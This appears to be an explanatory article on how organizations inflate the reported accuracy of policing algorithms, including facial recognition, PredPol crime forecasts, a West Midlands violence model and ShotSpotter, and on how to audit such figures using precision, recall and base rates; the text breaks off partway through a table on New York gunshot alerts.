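# Why organizations inflate the reported performance of the AI systems they deploy, and how to audit it

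## What a success figure for an AI system measures

Public bodies use software to pick out cases for attention, such as benefit claims that may be fraudulent, streets where a burglary may happen, or faces that resemble one on a police list. Some of this software is machine learning, which developers fit to past examples instead of writing its rules by hand, and some is simpler scoring or matching. The organization that uses such a system on people is its deployer, and the company that sells it is the vendor. Either may publish a success figure, which is a number presented as evidence that the system works. It can be an accuracy rate, a multiple such as "ten times better than chance", or a sum of money saved.

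Few of the people who rely on success figures can check them. A councillor voting on a contract sees the percentage but not the case files, and the same is usually true of a journalist or a judge. When outsiders have obtained the files, many published figures have turned out to be inflated, meaning false, unsupported, or true but chosen or worded so that readers infer better performance than the data show. The terms for distinguishing these come mostly from statistics and medical testing, and the calculations are short.

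### Counting right and wrong flags

A system either flags a case or does not, and the case either has the condition sought or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. In fraud detection, for example, flagging a fraudulent claim is a true positive, and flagging an honest one is a false positive. Not flagging a fraudulent claim is a false negative, and not flagging an honest one is a true negative.

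Sorting cases into these four groups requires ground truth, the best available record of what was really the case, such as the result of a finished investigation, a laboratory test or an identity check. Ground truth is often incomplete because organizations investigate only the cases that the system flagged. They then know their true and false positives but can only guess at the frauds they missed, unless they also investigate a control sample of randomly chosen cases, including unflagged ones, in the same way as the flagged cases.

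Suppose an agency runs a fraud model over 100,000 benefit claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The model flags 900 of the fraudulent claims and 4,950 of the 99,000 honest ones. The common measures of the model's success are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all cases that really have the condition, before any system comes in | 1,000 of 100,000 = 1% |
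| Recall | Share of all true cases that the system flags | 900 of 1,000 = 90% |
| False positive rate | Share of negative cases that the system wrongly flags | 4,950 of 99,000 = 5% |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that turn out to be correct | 900 of 5,850 = about 15% |
| Accuracy | Share of all cases, flagged or not, that the system gets right | 94,950 of 100,000 = about 95% |
| Lift | Precision divided by the base rate | about 15 |

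The agency could truthfully announce that its model is 95% accurate and 15 times better than random selection at finding fraud. A claimants' charity could reply, just as truthfully, that 85% of the people the model flags have not committed fraud.

Accuracy is the weakest of the three as a guide to whether the model is useful. A model that flags no claims at all gets all 99,000 honest claims right and all 1,000 frauds wrong, so its accuracy is 99%, four points higher than that of the model that catches 900 frauds. When a condition is rare, nearly all of a system's accuracy comes from true negatives, the cases it correctly identifies as not having the condition.

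The relation between precision and the other measures is worth writing out, because it explains a good many disappointments. Let p be the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Out of N cases, p·N have the condition and the system flags r·p·N of them. The remaining (1−p)·N do not have it, and the system flags f·(1−p)·N of those. Precision is the correct flags over all flags, and N cancels:

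precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1−p))

With p = 0.01, r = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the precision is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15%. The model's own properties, r and f, look respectable, but precision is low because there are 99 honest claims for every fraudulent one. The small error rate on honest claims therefore produces more flags than the high detection rate on fraudulent ones. Keeping r and f fixed and changing only the base rate gives the following precision:

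| Base rate | Precision | Accuracy | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 92.5% | 1.9 |
| 10% | 67% | 94.5% | 6.7 |
| 1% | 15% | 95% | 15.4 |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 95% | 17.7 |

As the condition gets rarer, accuracy rises slightly and lift approaches r/f, which is 18 here, but precision falls sharply. A vendor that tests its product on a tidy set of files, half of them fraudulent, will correctly measure a precision of 95%. A deployer that runs the same product on a real caseload with 1% fraud should expect 15%. In practice r and f may change too, usually for the worse, because real cases are messier than test files.

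Lift can also mislead because it compares the system with random selection, and hardly any agency picks its cases at random. The fair baseline is the performance of whatever the agency would otherwise do, which is sometimes random selection but more often a simple rule or the judgement of existing staff. If caseworkers following up tip-offs are right one time in four, a model with a lift of 15 and a precision of 15% is less precise than they are, though it may still find frauds that nobody would have tipped off.

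Precision can also make a system look better than it is. Most systems score each case and flag those above a threshold the deployer chooses. If there are 1,000 frauds and the threshold is so high that the model flags only the ten most blatant, precision may reach 100% while recall is only 1%. A reader therefore needs at least precision, recall and the base rate, but published results commonly include only one of them.

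### Live facial recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police has used live facial recognition on the streets since 2016. For years, the force and its critics calculated very different error rates from the same trials, almost entirely because they disagreed about what to divide by.

In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, a High Court ruling on the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition policy, the judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) describe how the system works. Officers assemble a watchlist of people they are looking for, and the software converts each person's photograph into a set of numbers called a biometric template. Cameras film a stretch of street, and the software makes a template of each passing face and scores its similarity to those on the watchlist. If a score exceeds a preset threshold, officers get an alert, compare the two pictures and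 decide whether to act. Otherwise, the software deletes the passer-by's template at once.

In the terms above, an alert is a flag, the condition sought is being on the watchlist, and the base rate is the tiny share of passers-by who are on it. A false positive can lead to a police stop. On 23 February 2024, near London Bridge station, the system matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers doubted the match but still questioned Thompson and made him prove who he was. When he declined to give fingerprints, they threatened him with arrest.

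London's Metropolitan Police held ten trials of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019. Fussey and Murray observed the last six, from the control room and on the street, for *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019). The system produced 46 matches in those six trials. Fussey and Murray excluded four, three because street teams were not yet in place and one because it was a duplicate. Officers judged 16 of the remaining 42 not credible and took no action. They tried to stop the person in the other 26 cases but lost four people in the crowd. Of the 22 people whose identity they checked, eight were the person on the watchlist and 14 were somebody else.

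These few counts give several error rates. Of the 22 people stopped, 14 were the wrong person, which is 64%. Reviewers of a similar trial in South Wales treated the human operators' judgement as ground truth, and that method gives an error rate here of 16 in 42 matches, or 38%. Newspapers preferred to count only the eight verifiably correct matches out of 42 (19%) as right, which makes the other 81% wrong.

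The Met used a different denominator for its own error rate, which was 0.1%. According to a privacy advocate quoted by the technology news site Verdict, the force divided its incorrect matches by the number of people whose faces the cameras scanned. Thousands of people walk past in an hour and nearly all of them set off no alert, so almost any system will score well on this measure. Accuracy has the same weakness, because a large number of true negatives raises the score.

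The 81% was not quite sound either, and Fussey and Murray warned against reading their result to mean that only eight matches were right. Nobody checked the identity of the 16 people officers dismissed as false matches or the four who got away, so the precision lay somewhere between 8 of 42 and 28 of 42. If the officers were right about the 16, the range narrows to between 8 and 12 of 42, or 19% to 29%, which is still poor. The trade journalist Tony Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, wrote that four in five of the people identified were innocent, but the 42 matches do not establish that. The Met declined to comment on the researchers' draft and attacked the findings once they were public.

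Despite the dispute, the per-face rate became the official measure. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), part of the professional guidance for British forces, defines the false alert rate as false alerts divided by everyone who passes through the camera's zone, and says it should be 0.1% or less in most settings. This limit is so lax that a force could meet it even if most of its alerts were false. In the year to September 2025, the Met scanned about three million faces and had a little over 2,000 correct alerts. With a false alert rate of exactly 0.1%, it would also have had about 3,000 false alerts, giving a precision of about 41%.

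All this predates the Met's present system. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reported a false alert rate of 0.0003% for the year to September 2025, again per face scanned. Jacques (2025), in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, also gives the number of alerts for the same period. There were 2,077, of which ten were false, a precision of 99.5%. The force also publishes data for each deployment. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists a total of about 2,400 alerts up to 7 September, 13 of them false, from roughly four million faces.

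| Deployments | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts per face scanned | Correct share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met trials observed in 2018–19 | thousands an hour | 42 | about 0.1% (the Met's figure for its trials) | 19% verified |
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 0.0003% | 99.5% |
| Met, January to 7 September 2026 | about 4 million | about 2,400 | 0.0003% | 99.5% |
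| British Transport Police pilot, 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 0.0003% | 0% |

The improvement is real by either method. However, the Met's own officers judged whether alerts were correct, with no outside observers in the van, and the 2026 rows list around 40 alerts as true but unconfirmed. If all of those were false, precision would still be near 98%.

The last row of the table is the best argument against the per-face rate. British Transport Police tried the technology at London railway stations, and *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a post by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against facial recognition, reports one false alert and no correct ones. The error rate per face is the same as the Met's to the last published digit. In Croydon, where the Met ran fixed cameras from October 2025, Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop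 from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports one false alert in 470,000 faces. The two pilots have nearly the same error rate per face, yet the Met says it made over 100 arrests in Croydon in the first three months alone. One alert is far too few to estimate precision, and the station result may be bad luck, or nobody on the watchlist may have passed the cameras.

The cameras may also have missed people on the watchlist. Neither denominator can reveal such failures of recall, because nothing records that a person on the watchlist walked past without an alert. The College of Policing says a force can measure recall only by putting known people, such as its own staff, on a test watchlist and sending them past the cameras. The Met's deployment record has columns for faces, alerts, errors and arrests, but none for the people the system missed. Its 2025 announcement calls the technology "effective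 and accurate" on the strength of the false alert rate, which bears on accuracy but hardly at all on effectiveness.

An alert counts as correct if the person is on the watchlist, but the watchlist includes people police are not seeking to arrest, such as registered sex offenders whose court conditions officers want to check. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2025, officers stopped 30 such people and found three in breach. Of the 2,077 alerts in the Met's reporting year, 962 (46%) led to an arrest. Garbett (2026), in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, counts 1,130 arrests in calendar 2025 and 925 people whom officers stopped but took no further action against. Garbett is a Green member of the London Assembly who wants the Met to stop using the technology, and most of the 925 were not stopped because of a software error. Still, "99.5% correct" does not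 mean that 995 of every thousand alerts identify a fugitive.

An overall rate is also an average over everyone, so it can hide differences between groups. Eight of the ten people falsely flagged by the Met's facial recognition in the year to September 2025 were black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The Met answered that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Ten cases are too few to prove a bias or to rule one out, so a sound audit attaches a confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data, to any rate it reports.

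### False, unsupported, and true but misleading

Inflated figures come in three kinds, and an auditor needs different evidence to expose each.

A false figure contradicts the data behind it because someone miscounted, added up the wrong column, or made the number up. If the benefit agency in the example announced a precision of 50%, anyone with access to its case files could disprove the figure by recounting. False figures are the simplest to deal with, provided that the files exist and the agency will hand them over.

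A success figure is unsupported when there is no data behind it that could show whether it is correct. The most common example is probably a recall figure from an organization that has never examined the cases its system did not flag. An organization can't know that it catches 90% of fraud without knowing how much fraud there is. Prevented-loss figures can also be unsupported, because they depend on an estimate of what would have been lost without the system, which nobody can observe. They are only as reliable as that estimate. A milder example, with no number attached, comes from the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, from April 2026, in which the commissioner, Mark Rowley, says that the technology saves officer time and "ultimately saves money". Garbett had asked the Mayor of London what the deployments cost and learned that nobody collates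 specific costs, and the Met would not disclose how many officers attend them. The saving could be large, but there is no published basis for saying so.

A success figure can be accurate and still mislead if readers misunderstand what it measures, and a recount won't reveal the problem. People who hear that a system makes one error in a thousand tend to think that an alert is 99.9% likely to be right. In 2019, the Metropolitan Police's one-in-a-thousand figure for facial recognition was the chance that a random passer-by would set off a false alert. The chance that a given alert was right was about one in five. To expose this kind of misleading figure, an auditor has to ask for the numerator and denominator, then calculate the ratio the reader needed.

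A success figure can mislead without anyone lying. The rate of false alerts per face scanned is a legitimate measure, which engineers use to compare systems because it does not depend on how many wanted people happen to walk by. It is also a passer-by's own risk of a false alert. An analyst can compute the rate properly, following national guidance, and pass it to a press office that prints it without the denominator. Headlines can then turn it into a claim about how often the police stop the wrong person. In 2023, when the Met was quoting one in 6,000, Big Brother Watch complained that the force had picked a measure that made the system look better than it was. The measure did have that effect, but a true figure on the campaigners' side was distorted in much the same way. A finding that 81% of matches were "not verifiably correct" became a claim that 81% of suspects were innocent.

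Whether a figure misleads can also change while the method behind it stays the same. The Met calculates its false alert rate today as it did in 2019. A reader who took the 2019 rate to mean that alerts were almost always right was badly mistaken. The same inference from the 2025 rate is still bad reasoning, but its conclusion is roughly right.

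## Crime forecasts in New Jersey and a British violence model

Crime forecasts are harder to check than facial recognition alerts, which an officer can usually confirm or rule out within minutes by asking the person for identification. If software predicts a burglary on a street tonight, police patrol it and no burglary follows, the forecast may have been wrong or the patrol may have deterred the burglar. A vendor can explain away almost any miss this way. The forecasts that the company PredPol made for Plainfield, New Jersey, are easier to check because the police there hardly ever acted on them.

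### How PredPol chose its boxes

PredPol, which renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, sold police departments daily lists of places to patrol. Its software divided the city into squares about the size of a block and used the type, time and address of reported crimes to score every square for the coming shift. Officers got a map of the top-scoring squares.

Two of the company's founders published the method with five co-authors. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, adapted a model that seismologists use for aftershocks. The rate of crime to expect in box n at time t is

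λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω·e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where the sum runs over earlier crimes in the box, at times tᵢ. The first term, μₙ, is the box's steady background rate, estimated from the past 365 days. Each crime then adds a temporary bump, because one crime tends to raise the risk of another in the same place soon afterwards. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω sets how fast the bump fades. The software re-estimated these values from fresh data every morning, so it counts as machine learning, though of a simple kind.

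In practice the boxes moved slowly. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, 97% of them were in the same place the next day and 62% were still there a month later. Of the boxes that a human crime analyst placed, 27% were in the same place the next day and 3% a month later. So in large part the software kept sending officers to the places with the most reported crime over the past year.

### The trials in Los Angeles and Kent

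The strongest published evidence for the software comes from the same paper, which reports trials in Los Angeles and Kent, England, between 2011 and 2013. Mohler and Brantingham co-founded PredPol, and three more of the seven authors sat on its advisory board, as the paper's acknowledgements disclose. The other two worked for the police forces that hosted the trials.

The researchers first tested accuracy with forecasts that officers did not see, so patrols could not affect the result. The software and a crime analyst each placed 20 boxes per 12-hour shift, and the researchers counted how many of the later crimes fell inside, which is the measure the previous section calls recall.

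| Division | Software | Analyst | Map of the last seven days' crimes | Land inside the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 0.11% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 0.12% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 1.32% |

The software correctly predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as many crimes as the analysts did, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It also beat simple maps of crime from the past three and seven days. The trials did not test a simple map of the past year, which would have been a more informative baseline because the software relies heavily on a year's counts. However, the paper cites earlier work in which similar models beat long-run maps of homicide.

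The paper does not report precision, but its counts allow an estimate. In Southwest, the software placed about 4,700 boxes over 117 days and 46 crimes fell inside them, so at most about one box in a hundred had a crime. In Kent, the figure was about one in fifty. A hit rate near 1% was therefore normal for this software in the trials its founders ran.

The second test, in Los Angeles only, measured whether the patrols reduced crime. Each day, officers in a division got either the software's map or the analyst's, chosen at random. The maps looked identical, and officers did not know there were two kinds. This is a good design, and the test ran for 510 division-days in three divisions.

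The widely repeated 7.4% fall in crime is relative to an estimate of crime with no patrols in the boxes. Mohler and colleagues fitted a line to daily crime against the minutes that officers spent in the boxes. On software days, 1,000 extra minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that works out to 4.3 fewer crimes a week per division, against an estimated 58 if nobody had patrolled the boxes. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's research site, nevertheless reports the 7.4% as a gain over patrols based on analysts' forecasts.

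The study randomly assigned which map officers used, but not how long they stayed in the boxes. Officers went there when they had time to spare, and they have less of it on days with many crimes, so some of the link between more patrol and less crime could come from crime reducing patrol time. The same distortion should affect analyst days, so the useful comparison is between the two lines. The analysts' line was about half as steep and statistically indistinguishable from flat. However, the paper doesn't test whether the two slopes differ. Its published figures imply a difference of about 0.5 crimes per 1,000 minutes, with a standard error of about 0.7, so the true difference could easily be zero.

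The randomly assigned software and analyst days can be compared using only the crime totals in the paper's tables. Foothill division had 346 burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars on its 62 software days and 347 on its 62 analyst days. Southwest had 981 and 986, over 117 days each. In North Hollywood the daily averages were 8.7 and 8.9. With about 2,000 crimes on each side, chance alone shifts such totals by around 3%, so the trial does not demonstrate a benefit, though it cannot rule out a small one.

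Mohler and colleagues also converted the 4.3 crimes a week into money, projecting that society would save $17,258,801 a year if the whole Los Angeles force used the software. This estimate of prevented losses is given to the dollar, but it depends on the same uncertain line, extended to divisions that were not in the trial. The comparison is again with no patrol. By the same method, patrols based on analysts' maps would save $8.2 million.

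The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy took the trial at face value. Its *Micro Places*, an entry in a database of policing studies, rates the trial "Very Rigorous; Effective". Kent Police had the best accuracy results of any site but later cancelled its PredPol contract. The force said it had been "challenging" to show that the program reduced crime, according to Wilding and Burgess in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*, a 2026 investigation for Liberty Investigates and WIRED. Forecasts can be more accurate than an analyst's and still make no visible difference to crime, because so little crime happens in each box.

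### The check in Plainfield

In January 2021 reporters at The Markup, a newsroom that covers technology, downloaded PredPol's forecasts for dozens of police departments from an unprotected server. To score the forecasts fairly, they also needed to know which boxes officers had visited. They asked 38 departments for those records, and most said they had none or that the records were not public. Only Plainfield, a city of about 54,000 people, supplied enough of them.

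Plainfield's records contained so few visits that the reporters at first thought they were incomplete. Police officials then explained that the department had paid for the software and given it data but had rarely, if ever, used it to direct patrols, so any visit to a box was a coincidence. The department had therefore unintentionally run a version of the silent test, with ten months of forecasts and almost no police response.

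The Markup's *How we assessed the accuracy of predictive policing software* (2023) describes how reporters matched forecasts to crime reports. Between 25 February and 18 December 2018 the software made 23,760 forecasts for Plainfield, 80 a day. Each specified a box, a police shift of about eleven hours and a type of crime: burglary, vehicle theft, gun crime, or robbery and aggravated assault combined. The reporters removed the 129 forecasts whose boxes officers had visited during the shift, which left 23,631. They counted a forecast as correct if police had a report of that type of crime in the box during the shift.

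The reporters resolved doubts in the company's favour. PredPol described its boxes as 500 feet square, but the address markers often sat off-centre, so the reporters drew boxes 600 feet square, which have 44% more area. They also checked hundreds of addresses by hand, because automatic mapping tools misplaced some by hundreds or thousands of feet.

Fewer than 100 of the 23,631 forecasts matched a reported crime, a success rate below half a percent. For robbery and aggravated assault, 32 of 5,722 forecasts were right, or 0.6%, but they covered only 20 separate crimes because some boxes overlapped. For burglary, the software made 10,141 forecasts, and eight of the city's 116 reported burglaries fell inside them, a success rate The Markup gives as 0.1%. In total, the forecasts covered 34 of the 336 reported crimes of the types the software forecast, a recall of 10%.

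Geolitica did not answer the reporters' questions. Captain David Guarino of the Plainfield police doubted that the software had made the department more effective. "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all," he said in The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*. The contract listed $20,500 for the first term and $15,500 for a further year.

Geolitica's website carried praise from a Plainfield sergeant who had since retired. He described a restaurant robbery ten feet from a forecast and said he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes. Guarino did not know of the incident. It may well have happened, since 20 robberies and assaults fell inside matching boxes that year. A vendor that makes 80 forecasts a day will almost always have a near-perfect hit to quote.

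Patrols preventing crimes can't explain the low hit rate in Plainfield, because The Markup scored only boxes with no recorded patrol, and adding back the 129 visited boxes barely changed the results. Unreported crime is a more serious limitation. The Markup cites an official estimate that only 41% of violent crime victims had told the police. If the unreported crimes followed the same pattern as the reported ones, the true hit rate for robbery and assault would have been about 1.4%, which is still low. Plainfield is also just one small city, and nobody outside the police and the company could check whether the software did better in Los Angeles, where it made around a thousand forecasts a day.

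### What a random box would have hit

The Markup wrote that the software did slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map". We can estimate roughly how well random guessing would have done.

Plainfield covers about six square miles, enough for about 465 boxes of 600 by 600 feet. Each forecast covered 11.25 of the period's 7,128 hours, or 1 part in 634. If crimes were spread evenly across the city and the period, the chance that a given crime fell inside a random box and shift would be about 1 in 295,000 (465 × 634). With 139 reported robberies and aggravated assaults, a random forecast of those crimes would be right about once in 2,100 tries.

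| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| Reported crimes | 139 | 116 |
| Hit rate of the software | 0.56% | 0.08% |
| Estimated hit rate of a random box | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| Lift over random | about 12 | about 2 |
| Highest possible hit rate if each crime fell in one box | 2.4% | 1.1% |

The darts comparison is about right for burglary. The software made eight correct forecasts, and randomly placed boxes would have made about four. Chance would produce eight or more about one time in twenty. The comparison is unfair to the software for robbery and assault, where it made 32 correct forecasts and randomly placed boxes would have made about three.

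The last row of the table explains much of the headline. The software issued 80 forecasts a day in a city that averaged just over one reported crime a day of the types it forecast. Even a perfect forecaster would have been wrong about 98% of the time if it had to issue that many forecasts. The low hit rate is therefore partly due to the number of forecasts the company issued, and it does not prove that the model had learned nothing about where crime happens.

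Random boxes are a weak baseline because crime clusters, as police know. The Markup cites a study of Seattle in which half of all reported crime over 14 years occurred on 4.5% of the blocks. Patrolling only those blocks would give a lift of about 11, close to the software's best result in Plainfield. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the Seattle researchers picked the worst blocks with hindsight and counted every kind of crime. But the software also kept returning to the same places. Its 23,760 forecasts covered only about 360 locations, and a data sheet, The Markup's *Plainfield, N.J*, lists one block containing public housing that received forecasts on 98% of days.

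Ana Lalley, the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, whose department had used the software, reported something similar. Her officers believed their own knowledge of crime trends produced much the same forecasts. When the department complained, the company warned that the software might not work well in places with little crime. The missing test is to take a list of Plainfield's highest-crime corners from the year before and score it in the same way as the boxes. The reporters have published their code and data, so someone with the earlier crime reports could still run this test.

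The hit rate shows that a patrol had little chance of encountering a predicted crime in any single box. Visits in Plainfield lasted about 20 minutes of a 675-minute shift. An officer who stopped in a robbery box at a random moment would have been there during a robbery or assault about once in 6,000 visits. Any benefit had to come from deterrence, and the Los Angeles trial could not clearly distinguish a deterrent effect from chance. The Markup also asked the other 37 departments whether they could name an arrest that came directly from a forecast, and none could.

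### The Most Serious Violence model

A group of British police forces tried to score people rather than places, as PredPol had done, with a machine learning model meant to identify those about to commit serious violence for the first time. The model was part of the National Data Analytics Solution, a project that West Midlands Police led with Home Office funding. How the model's success figure rose and fell is unusually well documented because the project team had to submit its plans to a local ethics committee whose papers are public.

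The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019) contains the original claim. The model used records of crimes, custody and intelligence to score everyone already known to the police in four force areas on their risk of committing a first offence of most serious violence with a gun or a knife in the next 24 months. The developers trained it on data from before 2014 and tested it on 2015 and 2016. They reported a precision of 54% for the West Midlands and 74% for West Yorkshire, and called the model "nearly ready" for use.

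Four months later, the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *National Data Analytics Solution Submission to WMP Ethics Committee, March 2020* (2020) disclosed a coding error in the definition of the training dataset that invalidated the claim. The developers had found the error while preparing the model for live use, when they examined how a new data structure would affect its inputs. After correcting it, they could not identify people before a first gun or knife offence "with any degree of precision". By July they had told the committee that the real precision was "significantly lower" than 54 or 74 in 100.

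The team did not explain what the code had got wrong. A training definition determines who counts as an example of a future offender and which of that person's records the software may use. A mistake there could include people who had already offended or records from after the offence, and either would make future offences look easier to predict than they are. The developers had tested the model on later years, a standard safeguard against a model that has only memorised its examples, but that test would repeat the mistake if the same code defined the test cases.

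Other checks also missed it. A reviewer from outside the project, who worked for its delivery partner, had suggested different algorithms and a different balance of training examples. A forensic psychologist had been asked to assess whether the warning signs fitted clinical experience. An independent academic evaluation was promised for later. None of these checks involved rebuilding the dataset from the raw records, which was probably necessary to find the problem.

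The claimed precision of 74% was high enough to be suspect. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *National Data Analytics Solution* (2020), the team's July submission, gives a base rate for serious violence of any kind of 1.9% among about 400,000 people. First offences with a gun or knife must be rarer still. That precision would therefore have meant a lift of at least 39, for offences that are often impulsive. PredPol's best lift in Los Angeles, by its founders' own measure, was about 17.

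The team then made the prediction task easier by dropping the requirements that the offence be a first one, that it involve a weapon, and that the weapon be a gun or knife. Precision improved with each easier version, but even on the easiest it was lower than the team had previously believed it had achieved. Many of the people at the top of the new list were already well known to the police, who had often tried to intervene with them.

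This time the submission included a baseline, West Midlands Police's existing scheme for choosing people for help to prevent knife crime, called Project Guardian. In a replay on historical data, Guardian picked 65 people, of whom 24 (37%) went on to commit serious violence within two years. Of the 29 whom the model also rated as an elevated risk, 13 (45%) did. The team took this as a sign that the model could improve existing decisions. That may be right, but the numbers are small enough for chance to explain the gap, and helping only those 29 people would have left out 11 of the 24 future offenders. The team called the results preliminary and said it would not use the model until it had more results.

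The 2019 claim did not include recall. The July submission suggests flagging, for example, 2,000 people, of whom at least 600 would offend. At a base rate of 1.9%, there would be about 7,600 offenders, so the list would include about 8% of them. When the same committee considered the project's modern slavery model, it asked the team to report how many people the model would identify, how many of those would be wrongly identified, and how many it would miss. If the violence model's first results had been reported this way, the missing recall would have been obvious, but the coding error would have stayed hidden.

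### Where police forecasting stands in 2026

By November 2021 the project had paused the Most Serious Violence model, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *National Data Analytics Solution* (2022). When asked in December 2025, West Midlands Police, the lead force, said it had four machine learning models in use.

Geolitica was due to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter and best known for gunshot detection, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved its customers to SoundThinking's own patrol product. A SoundThinking executive told The Markup that the company had not bought the code that made the crime forecasts. Geolitica had already been moving away from forecasting. In its 2022 pitch to police in San Ramon, California, only the most expensive of three packages included automated patrol guidance, and the city bought the cheapest.

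British police still use forecasts about people. Wilding and Burgess obtained more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 models that Avon and Somerset Police had run between 2017 and 2024, and gave them to Eticas, a firm that audits algorithms. Eticas found that most of the models had low precision. The precision of one model, for predicting burglars, stayed under 10% for more than three years. The force replied that it had never deployed that model and that an automatic process had kept scoring an old file.

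Two other models from the same region, which scored children for the risk of sexual and criminal exploitation, did reach frontline staff in Bristol. The city council stopped using them in 2023 after its staff lost trust in the results. Independent reviewers who wanted to test the models could not find the source code or a list of their variables, so nobody can now tell how well they worked.

The force's main tool, an app for managing offenders, has better reported results. In its latest audit data, about three in four of the people it flags do offend, and it finds one in three of those who offend. The violence model was supposed to have the same precision in West Yorkshire, but the app has a much easier task, scoring people whom police have linked to a recent offence. Without the base rate of offending in that group, the app's lift over random selection is unknown.

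Andy Marsh, the chief constable who championed these models, now runs the College of Policing, which sets standards for forces in England and Wales. He says the College is examining about 100 AI tools that police already use, including predictive ones, and will test them rigorously and spread the ones that work "like wildfire". Avon and Somerset Police says it is looking for an independent party to review its own tools.

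## Gunshot detection in New York

SoundThinking, which hired Geolitica's engineers, has a much larger business in ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that alerts police to gunfire. The company has long put the system's accuracy at 97%. In New York, police records confirm a shooting after roughly one alert in six. Neither figure measures how many alerts are right, although both come from real records. A gunshot that hits nobody may leave no trace, so alerts are even harder to verify than crime forecasts.

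### From a loud noise to an alert

The New York City Police Department (NYPD) signed its first contract for the system in 2014. By 2023 the system covered about 90 square miles with more than 2,000 sensors, which are ordinary microphones mounted high above the street. When at least three sensors pick up a sudden, sharp sound, they first send its time, its location and a short audio clip to the company's review centre, according to *ShotSpotter* (2026), the NYPD's official policy on the technology.

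A software classifier filters out sounds that are clearly not gunshots. Company employees then listen to the rest, study the waveforms, and either alert the police or dismiss the sound. They dismiss most of what the sensors detect. The company aims to finish within 60 seconds, and in June 2023 the average in New York was 43 seconds.

A draft of the NYPD policy said that ShotSpotter does not use artificial intelligence or machine learning. The department deleted the statement from the final version, saying that a public comment had pointed out the lack of standard definitions. A month later, SoundThinking's chief executive, Ralph Clark, told investors in the *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026) that the company applies "AI-based algorithms" to its sensor data. Because a person makes the final decision, any success figure for ShotSpotter measures the software and the reviewers together.

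### Where the 97% comes from

The company starts with all the alerts it published to its client police forces and subtracts errors, which it learns about mainly from the clients. When a force reports a possible error, ShotSpotter staff investigate. They may conclude that the alert was false, that the system missed or wrongly dismissed a real shooting, or that it placed the shooting more than 25 metres from the true spot. They may also decide that the client was mistaken, or that the shot was a kind the system is not meant to detect, such as one fired indoors.

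An alert therefore counts as correct unless a police force complains about it and the company agrees. Forces have little reason to complain about false alerts. Officers who find nothing at the location do not know whether the alert was wrong or the shooter left no evidence. A missed shooting is much easier to report, because there may be a victim in hospital.

ShotSpotter commissioned the data consultancy Edgeworth Analytics to audit its figures for 2019 and 2020, and the auditors put accuracy at 97.59%. The company then paid for a second audit, Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), which added 2021 and put accuracy at 97.69% for the three years. The total error rate was 2.31%, but only 0.36% of alerts were false, or about 2,400 of some 672,000. If these figures are correct, the system's precision was 99.6%.

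Edgeworth obtained the counts of alerts, clients' error reports with ShotSpotter's rulings on them, and some of the monthly scorecards that ShotSpotter sends to clients. It checked that these records agreed with one another and redid the calculation. These checks are enough to establish that ShotSpotter added up the reported errors correctly. The data Edgeworth lists include no recordings or police files, so it could not verify that a shot had been fired in any particular case.

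The auditors did consider whether some clients reported too few errors. When they removed the tenth of clients that reported errors least often, accuracy stayed above 96.6% in every year. They also recalculated accuracy as if these clients had reported errors as often as the client at the 10th percentile, and had been right each time. Accuracy again fell by less than one point. But nine-tenths of the others report errors more often than that client does. Both tests compare clients only with each other, so accuracy would look just as stable if every police force reported only a small fraction of its false alerts.

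New York's records suggest that this happens. In June 2023, officers classed 47 of 940 alerts as unfounded, meaning they attributed the noise to something else, such as firecrackers. That is 5%, about 14 times the company's figure for all its clients. Fireworks are common in June and the two figures come from different years, but the 47 include only alerts that officers could positively rule out as gunfire.

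### What the Comptroller's auditors counted

In June 2024, New York City Comptroller Brad Lander, the city's elected financial watchdog, published the *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*. The audit used a log in which the NYPD records what officers found after each alert. An alert counts as a confirmed shooting if there is physical evidence such as a gun or shell casings, or video, a witness, a victim, an arrest at the scene, or a 911 call reporting a shooting.

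The auditors began with July and September 2022, when 20% and 17% of alerts led to confirmed shootings. Because those shares were so low, they added January to June 2023, when the monthly share was between 8% and 13%. Over the eight months, 7,262 alerts did not lead to confirmed shootings.

| Outcome in June 2023 | Alerts | Share | Average time to close | Officer hours |
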